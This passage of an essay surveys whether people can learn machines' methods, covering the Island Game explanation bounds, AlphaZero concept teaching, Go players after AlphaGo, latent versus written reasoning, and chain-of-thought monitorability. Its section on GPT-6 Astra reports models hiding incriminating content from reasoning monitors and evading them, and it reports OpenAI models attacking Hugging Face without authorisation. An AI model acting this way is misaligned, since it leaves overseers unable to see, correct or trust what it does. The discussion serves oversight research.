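The first bound is about learning a rule. The team assumed that people learn by searching through the rules that might be correct, and that they can search only so far. Suppose that each clause (a single if-then statement) follows one of m templates and has one conclusion and at most j conditions, and that there are p terms to fill these places. This allows up to m × p^(1+j) different clauses. If n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in a group H can grasp, the bound for a program P is

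B(P, H) = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

The team conjectured that people do worse with the explanation than without it (E_ex < 0) if |S| > B(P, H), where |S| is the number of programs in the class the machine's program comes from.

The second bound depends on Cog(x), the mental effort of applying the machine's rule to a problem x. The team estimated this effort by counting the symbols a computer would handle while running the rule. A noughts and crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself. Finding a single legal move takes 34, because it involves three copies of the board and four other symbols. CogP(x) is the effort of solving the same problem with only the minimum knowledge, which for this game means knowing how to move and what counts as a win. If Cog(x) ≥ CogP(x), then E_ex ≤ 0, so the explanation brings no benefit, however simple the rule, because people could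 work out the answer at least as easily without it. Michie's window included no such comparison.

The team first tried noughts and crosses with university students, German schoolchildren and people recruited online. They found no consistent effect, which they attributed partly to how well the adults already knew the game. They then disguised the game as the Island Game. Nine territories lie on three islands, and each territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking all three territories on one island, or three that share a resource. Every move and every win corresponds to one in noughts and crosses, but players can no longer see the lines.

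Their program MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two and three moves. Two of the rules refer to a "pair", which a player has when they hold two places of a winning set and the third is empty.

| Rule | In words | Clauses | Within the first bound? | Less work than solving directly? | Effect on online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | Make the move that wins | 1 | Yes | No | None found |
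| Win in two | Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent none | 2 | Yes | Yes | Helped |
| Win in three | Make a move that gives you one pair; once your opponent has blocked it, win in two | 7 | No | Yes | Harmed |

The three-move rule fails the first bound. Written out in full, it has seven clauses, including the two for winning in two. There are four templates, two terms (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, so each clause multiplies the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. The team judged that the online participants could grasp two clauses and that a group of students in Bamberg could grasp four. The first bound is therefore 32² = 1,024 programs for the online participants and 32⁴ = 1,048,576 for the students. Seven clauses allow 32⁷, or about 34 billion. The rule passes the second bound because counting pairs is much less work than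 searching three moves ahead, but people who cannot grasp the rule don't benefit from this.

The main comparison used two groups of 29 online participants, all with middling scores on a first test of fifteen positions. Both groups trained on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and then learning which was right. One group also saw an explanation in words and pictures. The final test used rotated and reflected versions of the first fifteen positions. The group with explanations did better than the other at winning in two moves (p = 0.028), but its performance at winning in three fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). The same comparison among the Bamberg students had only nine people, two of them without explanations, which is too few to draw conclusions from.

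Ai and colleagues think the harm came from learning part of a rule. A player who remembers to make one pair but forgets what has to follow will approve of many bad moves. Michie and Johnston had warned that too much information is useless to a supervisor. In this experiment, an accurate explanation of a correct method left people playing worse than before, so a designer can't assume that explaining more is at least harmless.

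The evidence for the exact limits is much weaker than the evidence that explanations can do harm. The team derived the limits of two and four clauses from what participants wrote about their own strategies in the same experiment, so they partly fitted the limits to the data they used to test them. Three rules from one game are also too few to separate the effect of a rule's size from the difficulty of the problem it solves. A simpler account, that long explanations of hard problems confuse people, would fit the results equally well.

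The bounds also depend only on the number of symbols, not on their meaning, as did Michie and Johnston's 1984 definition. The students in Osnabrück did better when a program used "mother" in place of q2, although its size was the same. A measure that gives both versions the same score doesn't account for how meaningful names help people.

### Moving the window

Teaching can change a group's limits. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) found that people understood concepts better when the concepts were presented in order of increasing complexity. Some people taught this way rediscovered strategies that divide a problem into smaller ones. One such strategy is merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. When participants also saw explanations derived from what the machine had learned, they adapted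 their own strategies and performed better.

The seven-clause rule may therefore be too hard to learn only for people who are shown it all at once in an hour-long experiment. The Island Game team had suggested teaching such rules in small steps. Shapiro did something similar for a computer when he divided a chess ending into nine subproblems before the program began learning. But this approach works only if the method has parts that people can understand separately. Nobody has found such parts in Thompson's table, and the masters who tried to divide a long computer win into phases could not agree on where the phases were.

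### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Metagol and MIPlain produce readable rules by design, so the engineer could object that these trials don't cover the hard case, a machine whose knowledge people can't easily read. AlphaZero is a better test because its knowledge is spread across the numbers in a network.

McGrath and colleagues had searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that people already had. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, by an overlapping team, searched it for concepts that people lacked. The team treated a concept as a direction in the space of numbers that the network computes for a position, and looked for directions that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects. They kept only concepts that were novel, meaning that they fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, and teachable, meaning that a weaker network chose AlphaZero's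 moves more often after training on examples of them.

Four grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated particular concepts, studied AlphaZero's play in those positions, and chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often at the end than at the beginning, though the team also described a case in which a grandmaster did not learn the concept. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), concludes that a machine can guide discovery and teaching even at the highest human level.

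Since the last positions were new, the grandmasters could not have copied moves they had just seen. They had carried something over from one position to another, which is more than Berliner and Day could do with Thompson's table. It is less certain what they carried over, because a move counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's. A grandmaster could raise his score by grasping the concept, or by noticing that AlphaZero tends to prefer a certain kind of move and guessing accordingly. No comparison group spent the same time on other positions, so some of the gain might have come from practice or from an easier final set. Four people are also too few to average out such differences.

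The filter for teachability limits the conclusion further. The team discarded concepts that another network could not learn, which was sensible if the aim was to teach. But the grandmasters saw only concepts that passed the filter, so their improvement is evidence only about those. The discarded concepts may include some that contribute a good deal to AlphaZero's strength.

### Go players after AlphaGo

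The largest body of evidence comes from Go, where a whole profession gained access to superhuman programs within a few years. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, a rating of 5,185, while no human player has passed 3,900. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Serious players now routinely use such programs to study and to review their games.

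*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, also summarises earlier work on Go by Choi and colleagues. They found that the quality of players' individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

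A natural experiment helped Shin and colleagues identify the cause. Some Korean players were serving in the army without access to the program, and they did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Military service may have disrupted their training in other ways, but the contrast makes it harder to attribute the general improvement to something unrelated to the programs, such as better coaching.

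Players might have improved by understanding the programs' reasons, by copying their moves or by finding new ideas of their own. The evidence for copying is strong. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares three centuries of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between the two grew slowly until 2017, when players could first use such a program at home, and then rose steeply. A natural explanation is that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on.

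Shin and colleagues also found that players' moves became more novel, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions after the programs arrived. *Computers and chess masters* interprets this as a sign that the programs enabled players to devise their own strategies. That may be right, but a move can be new to the record of human games either because a player invented it or because a player learned it from a program. Researchers also judge a move's quality by using a superhuman program to calculate how much the move reduces the chance of winning, so players who copy such a program score well. Separating the two explanations would require studying moves that were new to people and that the available programs did not recommend, or positions far from anything the player could have studied.

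Copying has some value. A player who memorizes an opening still has to cope with an opponent who departs from it, and the younger professionals could hardly have kept winning without understanding something. But better moves alone are not enough to support the reply to the engineer, since a child could also get them from a printed look-up table.

### Language models as teachers

In the Island Game trial, researchers had to turn the machine's rules into explanations by hand. If language models could do this, comprehensible methods would take much less human effort. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could, using a general strategy for finding faults.

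Participants saw a circuit in which exactly one gate was faulty, and had to choose the first test so as to find the fault in as few tests as possible. The best test splits the suspects as evenly as it can. If p is the proportion of suspects in the smaller part, the expected information from the test, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, a two-six split gives 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split gives 0.54. The team scored each answer by this measure, adjusted so that the best available test always scored 1.

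A logic-based program learned the strategy from a few circuits. Two language models specialising in code then described its rules in English, and reasoning models combined the descriptions into one explanation. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, rated the results, and the researchers checked the top quarter themselves. This check was necessary because several highly rated explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure.

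The trial's analysis covered 144 people recruited online. Forty learned from examples with feedback, 62 also received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts. All were tested on circuits, then on two disguised versions of the same problem, a blocked water system and a number hidden in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tests (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

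The model judges rated explanations written by language models above the handmade ones from the Island Game and sorting studies, even though the handmade ones had helped people. They gave higher ratings for context and detail, and did not lower them when an explanation took more work to read than the problem took to solve. A developer who relied on such ratings would have chosen the wrong explanations.

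Among the 56 people who had done best on their first question, the experts' short explanations did help with circuits, compared with either no explanation or the language models' versions. This was an exploratory analysis, and a single question is a rough way to identify good learners, so the result is mainly a reason to run another trial. The failure of the longer explanations is not conclusive either, because stronger models have since replaced those in the trial and participants received a fixed text. They could not tell the model which step they had not understood and ask for another example, which is the main thing a human tutor offers.

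### Where this leaves the reply

In 1984 the human window was a band on a diagram. Researchers can now check whether a method is inside the window for particular people by giving them the method and testing them on new cases. They have to test people because neither the length of a rule nor a language model's assessment has proved a reliable substitute.

These trials provide much less information about how often people will be able to follow a machine's best method. Researchers chose a family relationship, a child's game and a halving strategy because each has a short description, and they filtered AlphaZero's concepts for teachability. A fair estimate would need a sample of methods not selected for being easy to explain. More teaching would probably help people follow some of the difficult methods, but the trials give no reason to think it would work for all of them. In the Island Game,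 a rule with seven clauses was already too much for most people.

The measure also addresses only one of Michie and Johnston's two reasons for wanting comprehensible machines. It tests whether people can learn and use a machine's method, not whether they can recognise when the machine is wrong, as the officer at the air-defence computer must. In these experiments the machine's method was sound and the participants' task was to learn from it, so a high score doesn't prove that they would have noticed a mistake.

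## Language models: reasoning in words and without them, 2022 to 2026

The officer at Michie and Johnston's air-defence computer needs to know why it has reached a particular conclusion while there is still time to reject it. A large neural network would normally give him only the conclusion. But in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that language models solve harder problems if they first write out intermediate steps. The most capable AI systems now produce this text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers adopted it because it improved the answers, and people being able to read it was a side effect. An engineer who cares only about efficiency now has reasons to get rid of the text.

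### Why the steps are in words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each one, it passes vectors (long lists of numbers) up through a stack of layers. A large current model probably has around a hundred layers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. The number of layers limits how many operations can build on one another in a single pass. The model can use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, but information still moves only up the stack, so a result that first appears in the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token.

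When a language model writes out its working, the text can be part of the calculation as well as an account of it. In a school problem from Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and the task is to find how long she needs for three crosswords and eight sudokus. A model that answers at once has to do two multiplications and an addition in one pass. If it first writes "10 × 3 = 30" and "5 × 8 = 40", it can read those results back in and only has to add them. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a theoretical result that this type of network can solve a larger class of problems with intermediate text than without it.

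People can read what a language model writes because it learned from human writing. Developers first train the model to predict such writing, often train it further on solutions that people have written out step by step, and only then reward it for correct answers. Kempt and Lavie describe the result as an imitation of thinking out loud. They argue that this imitation is itself a form of reasoning, because the model can test what it has written, find mistakes and try again, even though it lacks much of what people rely on when they reason.

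In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that the company's researchers first saw results that made them confident they could scale up this kind of training in mid-2023. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. For a while after that, the most effective known way to get a machine to solve hard problems was also one that people could partly follow. Van Emden and Vellino had hoped for something similar in chess, where they expected human concepts to reduce the amount of computation needed.

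The text has already been useful to supervisors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. According to Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators had few ways to work out what had happened other than reading the models' chains of thought. An investigator could have found nothing comparable in Thompson's table. However, the text isn't always a faithful explanation, as the mismatch between how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds and how it describes adding suggests.

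### The case against words

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for a machine's thinking. They wrote that more efficient mechanisms "surely exist", using non-human languages that might rely on symbolic, distributed or continuous computation. They argued that a system could discover these mechanisms by learning from experience how to think.

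Silver and Sutton also worried that machines would inherit people's mistakes, as Slatter had about expert systems. A machine that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They acknowledged that systems further from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Their claim that a non-human language would be more efficient is a prediction, because they did not measure the difference. It is plausible, since human languages developed for talking to other people.

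A comparison of capacities gives the prediction some support. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set out the limits. If a vocabulary contains |V| tokens, a text of N tokens can carry at most

N × log₂|V| bits.

If the model instead passes on T steps, each made up of g vectors of d numbers, and each number holds B reliable bits, the limit is

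T × g × d × B bits.

GPT-2 Small, an old model still used in such experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers. One token can carry at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. One vector, stored with 16 bits for each number, takes up 768 × 16 = 12,288 bits, nearly 790 times as much. Tokens in real text carry less than 15.6 bits on average because much of the text is predictable. At the typist's rate of about one bit per keystroke, a four-letter token would carry about four bits.

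But a vector's storage size is a poor guide to how much information a model can use. Chen and colleagues warn that vectors may also hold noise and accidental correlations. Suppose that only one bit in each number is reliable, and that a written step takes ten tokens. The vector can then hold at most 768 reliable bits, only about five times the written step's limit of 156. The task may need far fewer. Picking out Carmen's 30 from the whole numbers below 1,024 takes ten bits, and room for thousands more does not help the model. Extra capacity helps only if the model has useful information to store and has learned to read it back.

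Some of the computing that machines use to communicate in words goes into transmitting them. In February 2025 two software engineers, Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko, built a demonstration called GibberLink at a hackathon. In it, one voice agent telephones another, which answers for a hotel, to ask about holding a wedding there. They begin in English, then switch to bursts of electronic tones once they have established that both are machines. The engineers set them up to do this because they considered generating human-sounding speech a waste of computing when no person is on the line.

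Michie and Johnston wanted factory robots to talk aloud so that supervisors could overhear them. People cannot understand GibberLink's tones by ear, but the tones encode ordinary text by a published scheme, so a supervisor with the right software can read every message. The demonstration also displayed the messages on a screen. Designers can often speed up communication between machines in this way without losing anything a person could have understood, but nobody has an equivalent decoder for the vectors inside a language model.

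### Feeding the vector back

In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues proposed to do without the words between one step and the next. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* describes their method, Coconut, which works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and then a marker that opens the latent reasoning.
2. The layers compute a final vector at the last position. An ordinary model would use it to choose a token, then look up that token's own vector as the next input.
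3. Coconut skips the choice of token and feeds the final vector straight back in as the next input.
4. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
5. A second marker closes the latent reasoning, and the model writes its answer in words.

To learn to reason in vectors, the model first learns to write out its steps. Training then replaces the written steps with vectors, one at a time, until no written steps are left. A later method, CODI, trains one model to reason in words and in vectors side by side, and adjusts the vector reasoning so that the model's internal state just before the answer matches its state when it reasons in words.

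Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained two small models to answer arithmetic problems and logic puzzles in four ways. They allowed six vectors for latent reasoning. The arithmetic problems were like Carmen's. In the logic puzzles, called ProsQA, the model must follow a chain of "every A is a B" statements, among many irrelevant ones, to decide which category something belongs to. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

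| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 Small | Arithmetic, Llama 3.2 1B | Logic, GPT-2 Small | Logic, Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written steps | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

On arithmetic, the latent methods used between 56 and 70 per cent fewer tokens than written steps, counting each vector as a token. CODI did almost as well as written steps, while Coconut did much worse. An earlier paper had reported 45.3 for Coconut on the Llama model. On the logic puzzles, both latent methods beat written steps. Coconut's developers offered the appealing explanation that a vector can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written sentence can state only one.

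Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this explanation by cutting the latent reasoning short. On the logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer even with no vectors. They then trained models that could answer in any of three ways, so that every method received the same training. Latent reasoning now scored within 0.4 percentage points of answering at once on these puzzles, so its advantage in the table had come from the training. On arithmetic, which required intermediate results, written steps beat latent reasoning in every comparison, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

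Other experiments from 2026 found a similar trade-off. In *Thinking in Latents*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) attached a few adjustable vectors to the question and refined them by passing everything through the model repeatedly until the vectors stopped changing much. This cut the number of written tokens by more than nine-tenths, but written steps were more accurate in all six comparisons, by about 4 to 11 points. The token count also overstates the saving, because each refinement is another pass through the model. On one set of problems the method needed about five passes per question, including those that wrote the answer, compared with 28 for written reasoning, but each refinement had to process the whole question again.

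*OneLatent* (2026) compressed the whole chain of thought into one vector. Lv, Sun and colleagues turned each written solution into an image, extracted a vector from it with a model built to read text in images, and trained their own model to reproduce that vector internally. Average output fell from 74.6 tokens to 6.8, while average accuracy fell by only 2.21 per cent, with most of the losses in arithmetic. The model's high scores on logic puzzles, including ProsQA, are less impressive if models can solve these puzzles without intermediate steps.

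All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones may make better use of vectors. The results so far support only part of Silver and Sutton's claim. Latent reasoning often takes less computation, but it has not yet proved more accurate on problems that have to be solved in stages.

These systems also learned to reason in vectors by following human examples. Chen and colleagues instead gave GPT-2 vectors to reason with and trained it only on whether its final answers were right. The model did not invent a useful way to reason in vectors, and it did no better than a model that answered at once. The training signal faded before it reached the later vectors, so the model never learned to use them. AlphaZero did find its own methods from results alone, so this may be a difficulty with one training procedure on a small network.

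### Reading the vectors

If latent reasoning is a compressed form of the written steps, people may be able to recover those steps from it. To try this, Dilgren and Wiegreffe simply compared each vector with the tokens in the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest. For Carmen's problem, the first vector was close to 3 and 10, and the token closest to the second was 30. Later vectors were close to 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70. These numbers follow the textbook solution in the right order, although the model had not written down any of the steps.

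They then searched the vectors automatically for complete correct solutions to many problems. When a model had answered correctly, they found one in 65 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the model and method. The search accepted alternative correct solutions and did not require numbers given in the question to appear in the vectors. When it did require them, the rate for three of the four systems dropped to between 8 and 17 per cent. These systems mostly stored results, such as 30, and not the numbers used to calculate them. The search found solutions taken at random from other problems in only 2 to 8 per cent of cases, so it was not just finding whatever it looked for.

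A supervisor usually won't have the correct solution to compare with, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that works without one. It assigns a possible calculation to a vector, then changes a number in the question to see whether the vector changes as it should. For example, if the question is changed so that Carmen does four crosswords, the vector near 30 should move to 40. For Coconut on GPT-2, they found a full set of steps that passed at least one of three such checks in 93 per cent of correct answers, and all three checks in 67 per cent. They found such sets far less often when the answer was wrong, so a supervisor could treat a failure to recover the steps as a warning.

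For Coconut, the recovery rate was as much as 49 points lower with the larger Llama model than with GPT-2. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that these models learned from written solutions, which probably made their vectors easier to read, and that a model that learns latent reasoning from the start might be far less readable. Finding a solution in the vectors also doesn't prove that the model used it.

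Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, try to make the vectors readable during training. They train a single model to reason in vectors and to translate those vectors into words. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

- **The answer error**, −(1/|A|) log p(A | question, vectors), where A is the correct answer and |A| its length in tokens. It is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability.
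- **The explanation error**, −(1/|C|) log p(C | vectors), where C is the written solution and |C| its length. It is low when the model can reconstruct the written steps from the vectors.

Only the first formula includes the question, so the model has no access to it when translating its vectors. It therefore can't solve the problem again and present the new solution as an explanation. Everything in the translation has to come from the vectors or from the model's general tendencies. Zhao and colleagues report that the method was more accurate and more efficient than the methods they compared it with, for text and for questions about images.

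The explanation error penalises vectors that the model cannot put into words, so it changes how the model represents the problem, as Michie and Johnston had wanted, instead of adding an explanatory front end afterwards. It is a weight in the sense used earlier for the second design criterion, because the model can trade a little readability for a better answer. A supervisor could still miss information that affects the answer, because a vector may contain more than the written solution, and the translation would show only the part that training taught the model to express.

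### How written reasoning drifts

Reasoning can also become harder to read even when it stays in words. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct final answers, with no human examples of reasoning in that stage. The model became much better at mathematics, but its chains of thought were hard to read and mixed languages. The reward did not discourage this, since a correct answer received the same reward however the model reached it.

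For R1, the version it meant people to use, DeepSeek added a reward for consistent language. This was the proportion of words in the chain of thought that belonged to the target language, and it was added to the reward for a correct answer. DeepSeek found that this slightly reduced the model's performance, but accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text. In a later test on a smaller model, performance fell in programming but not in mathematics.

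Here a developer measured something close to the sacrifice that Michie and Johnston said designers would have to make, and it was small. But counting words in the right language is a crude measure of whether people can follow the reasoning. A bilingual reader may easily follow a mixture of Chinese and English, and a text entirely in English can be hard to follow if it uses private abbreviations and skips steps. Astral Codex Ten reports that some models have developed a strange jargon.

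Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured the legibility of a model's reasoning by whether a weaker model could use it. They gave the weaker model progressively longer pieces of the reasoning and recorded how often it could then finish the problem correctly. The score is the average success rate over all lengths. This test resembles Michie's ultra-strong criterion, with a small language model in place of the student. Developers can't read millions of pages of reasoning themselves and may rely on cheaper models to do it, so legibility to weaker models matters.

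The team tested 84,396 chains of thought from twelve models on mathematics, science and legal reasoning puzzles. More accurate models tended to write text that was less useful to the weaker reader, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81 per cent of problems but ranked eleventh for usefulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for usefulness and third for accuracy, and the model ranked last for usefulness was in the middle for accuracy. The results therefore do not show that capable models must be hard to follow.

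The results from Roytburg and colleagues suggest that efficient reasoning can be hard to follow even when the model writes in plain language. Concise models tended to leave out steps that the weaker reader needed, although text length alone did not account for the team's rankings. A strong model can do those steps within a single pass and doesn't need to write them down, much as an expert might skip lines of a proof. The team had to leave out the leading commercial models because their makers supply only summaries of the reasoning, so customers can't check how readable the original text is.

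### The appeal of 2025 and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2025 around forty researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked developers to keep models' chains of thought readable. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, for instance whether it is about to cause harm. The paper gives two reasons why chains of thought should often reveal this. For hard enough tasks, the model has to use the text as working memory, and even for easier ones it tends to write down what it is doing.

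They called the opportunity fragile because both conditions could change. Further training for correct answers might make the text drift away from ordinary language, rewards for good-looking reasoning might make the text less honest, and latent reasoning might make written reasoning unnecessary. They recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. This is a weaker requirement than the certificate Michie and Johnston had imagined, because readable reasoning is only one consideration in those decisions.

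The first prominent dispute over this came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The publication The Information reported that part of the model was a looped transformer. Kahn explains that an ordinary model passes the vectors for a token through each layer once, while a looped one passes them through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. More of the work therefore happens without words. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to use the method, since many customers were complaining about the cost of advanced models.

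Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring chains of thought, and he and his colleagues insisted that they had limited the looping so that the reasoning stayed legible. People on both sides of the argument had signed the position paper (TNW, 2026). Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because competitors might take the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on a technical standard for the whole industry.

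OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, confirmed that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. The Stack reported that the model's technical document called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI's earlier research had been more reassuring, finding that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told that somebody was monitoring them.

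Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do when told to, not how it usually behaves. OpenAI also reported that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, receiving about half as many flags for serious misconduct in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. Astra may have misbehaved less. But if the flags came from monitors that read the chain of thought, it might have received fewer simply because it wrote down less of the incriminating information. A decline in monitorability therefore also makes other evidence about a model's conduct harder to interpret.

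Pachocki expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor for reasons unconnected with architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki 2026), a study he published with colleagues at OpenAI in November 2026, partly supports him. The researchers measured how well models reason without writing anything and how well they can control what they write, since either ability should make the text less revealing. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Training by reward and training on text produced by other models could both increase control. But some changes of architecture also improved reasoning without writing, which gives the critics some support.

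The team called these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concluded that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra, also released that month, was better than GPT-6 Astra at escaping this kind of monitoring in some tests, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Was the text ever the real process?

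One could reply that developers are losing less than they think. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that reasoning takes place in the model's internal vectors and that the text is "only a partial interface" to it. Wang compares this with the view that the reasoning takes place in the visible text, and with the view that any extra computing would help as much, whatever its form.

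Each view has some evidence. On some tasks, researchers have replaced the steps with meaningless filler tokens and kept much of the improvement, so the content of the steps cannot have been essential there. In other experiments, researchers could tell from a model's internal vectors whether its answer would be right, even before the relevant reasoning appeared in the text. Some systems force the answer to depend on the written steps, so the text clearly matters in those cases. Wang concludes that researchers should assume by default that the vectors carry the reasoning, but he allows for exceptions.

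He also describes a kind of experiment that would help settle the question, in which researchers change the content of a written step but keep the amount of computing the same. In Carmen's problem, they could replace "10 × 3 = 30" with "10 × 3 = 50". If the model then answers 90, it was relying on the text. If it still answers 70, it had worked out the result somewhere else, without using the written step. Many existing experiments change the text and the amount of computing together, so they cannot distinguish these cases.

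Wang's argument is a good reason not to treat a chain of thought as a faithful explanation of everything the model did, but a much weaker reason to stop protecting it. Korbak and colleagues described monitoring as an imperfect safeguard to use alongside others, and never claimed that the text was complete. The Hugging Face case showed that an investigator can learn a great deal from an incomplete record. If most of the reasoning does happen in vectors, the text is even more valuable until people can reliably read the vectors.

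The two positions are also compatible once we account for the difficulty of the task. A model can add two small numbers in a single pass, so whatever it writes about the sum may have little to do with how it got the answer. A task that needs hundreds of dependent steps is too long for one pass, so an ordinary model has to write down at least some intermediate results. Wang likewise accepts that chains of thought are most useful for monitoring when a harmful action would require explicit step-by-step work.

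That is somewhat reassuring, because the most dangerous tasks tend to be long. But what counts as long depends on the model. Each improvement in silent reasoning, whether from looping or better training, lets a model complete more steps before it has to write anything. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* points out that a sparser chain of thought is harder to interpret. Developers could ask a model to write down more than it needs to, as DeepSeek asked for consistent language. Because the extra text would be there for the reader's benefit, somebody would have to check that the model was still using it.

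## What comprehensible methods cost, and whether checking can replace them

DeepSeek gave up a little performance to keep its model's reasoning in one language. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued since at least 2001 about whether making a method readable has to reduce its performance.

### The dispute over accuracy and readability

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. He pictured nature as a box that turns inputs, such as a patient's age and test results, into an outcome, such as survival. Most statisticians (98 per cent, by his estimate) assumed a simple formula for what the box does and used data to estimate the numbers in the formula. The rest treated the contents of the box as unknown and looked for any procedure that predicted new cases accurately. Breiman, who had worked as a consultant for clients who paid for good predictions,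 sided with the minority and believed that simplicity and accuracy conflict.

He also doubted that we can learn how nature works from a readable formula. Two statisticians can fit different formulas to the same data, find that both pass the usual tests, and reach different conclusions. A person can understand such a formula even if it describes the world poorly.

One of his medical examples was predicting which patients would survive (summarised in Christensen, 2021, *Statistical modeling*). Logistic regression, which combines the inputs in a weighted sum, was wrong in 17.4 per cent of cases. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, was wrong in 12.3 per cent, or 51 fewer mistakes per thousand patients. The regression also picked out two inputs as the most important, but when it used only those two, it did worse than predicting that every patient would survive.

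The forest picked out two different inputs, and with either one alone it was wrong in 14.3 per cent of cases. This weakens Breiman's case, because anyone can draw the predictions of a one-input forest as a readable graph. That graph would be more accurate than the full regression and only two percentage points worse than the full forest, although it took an opaque method to find the input.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and readability must always conflict. Her claim was mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as a person's age or number of convictions. She argued that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on such data.

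Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information, yet a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. A longer form is also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, about 73 per cent of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one error.

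Rudin had also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms her team tried differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading the results, correcting errors in the data and trying again. Readability improved accuracy here because the team could see what had gone wrong.

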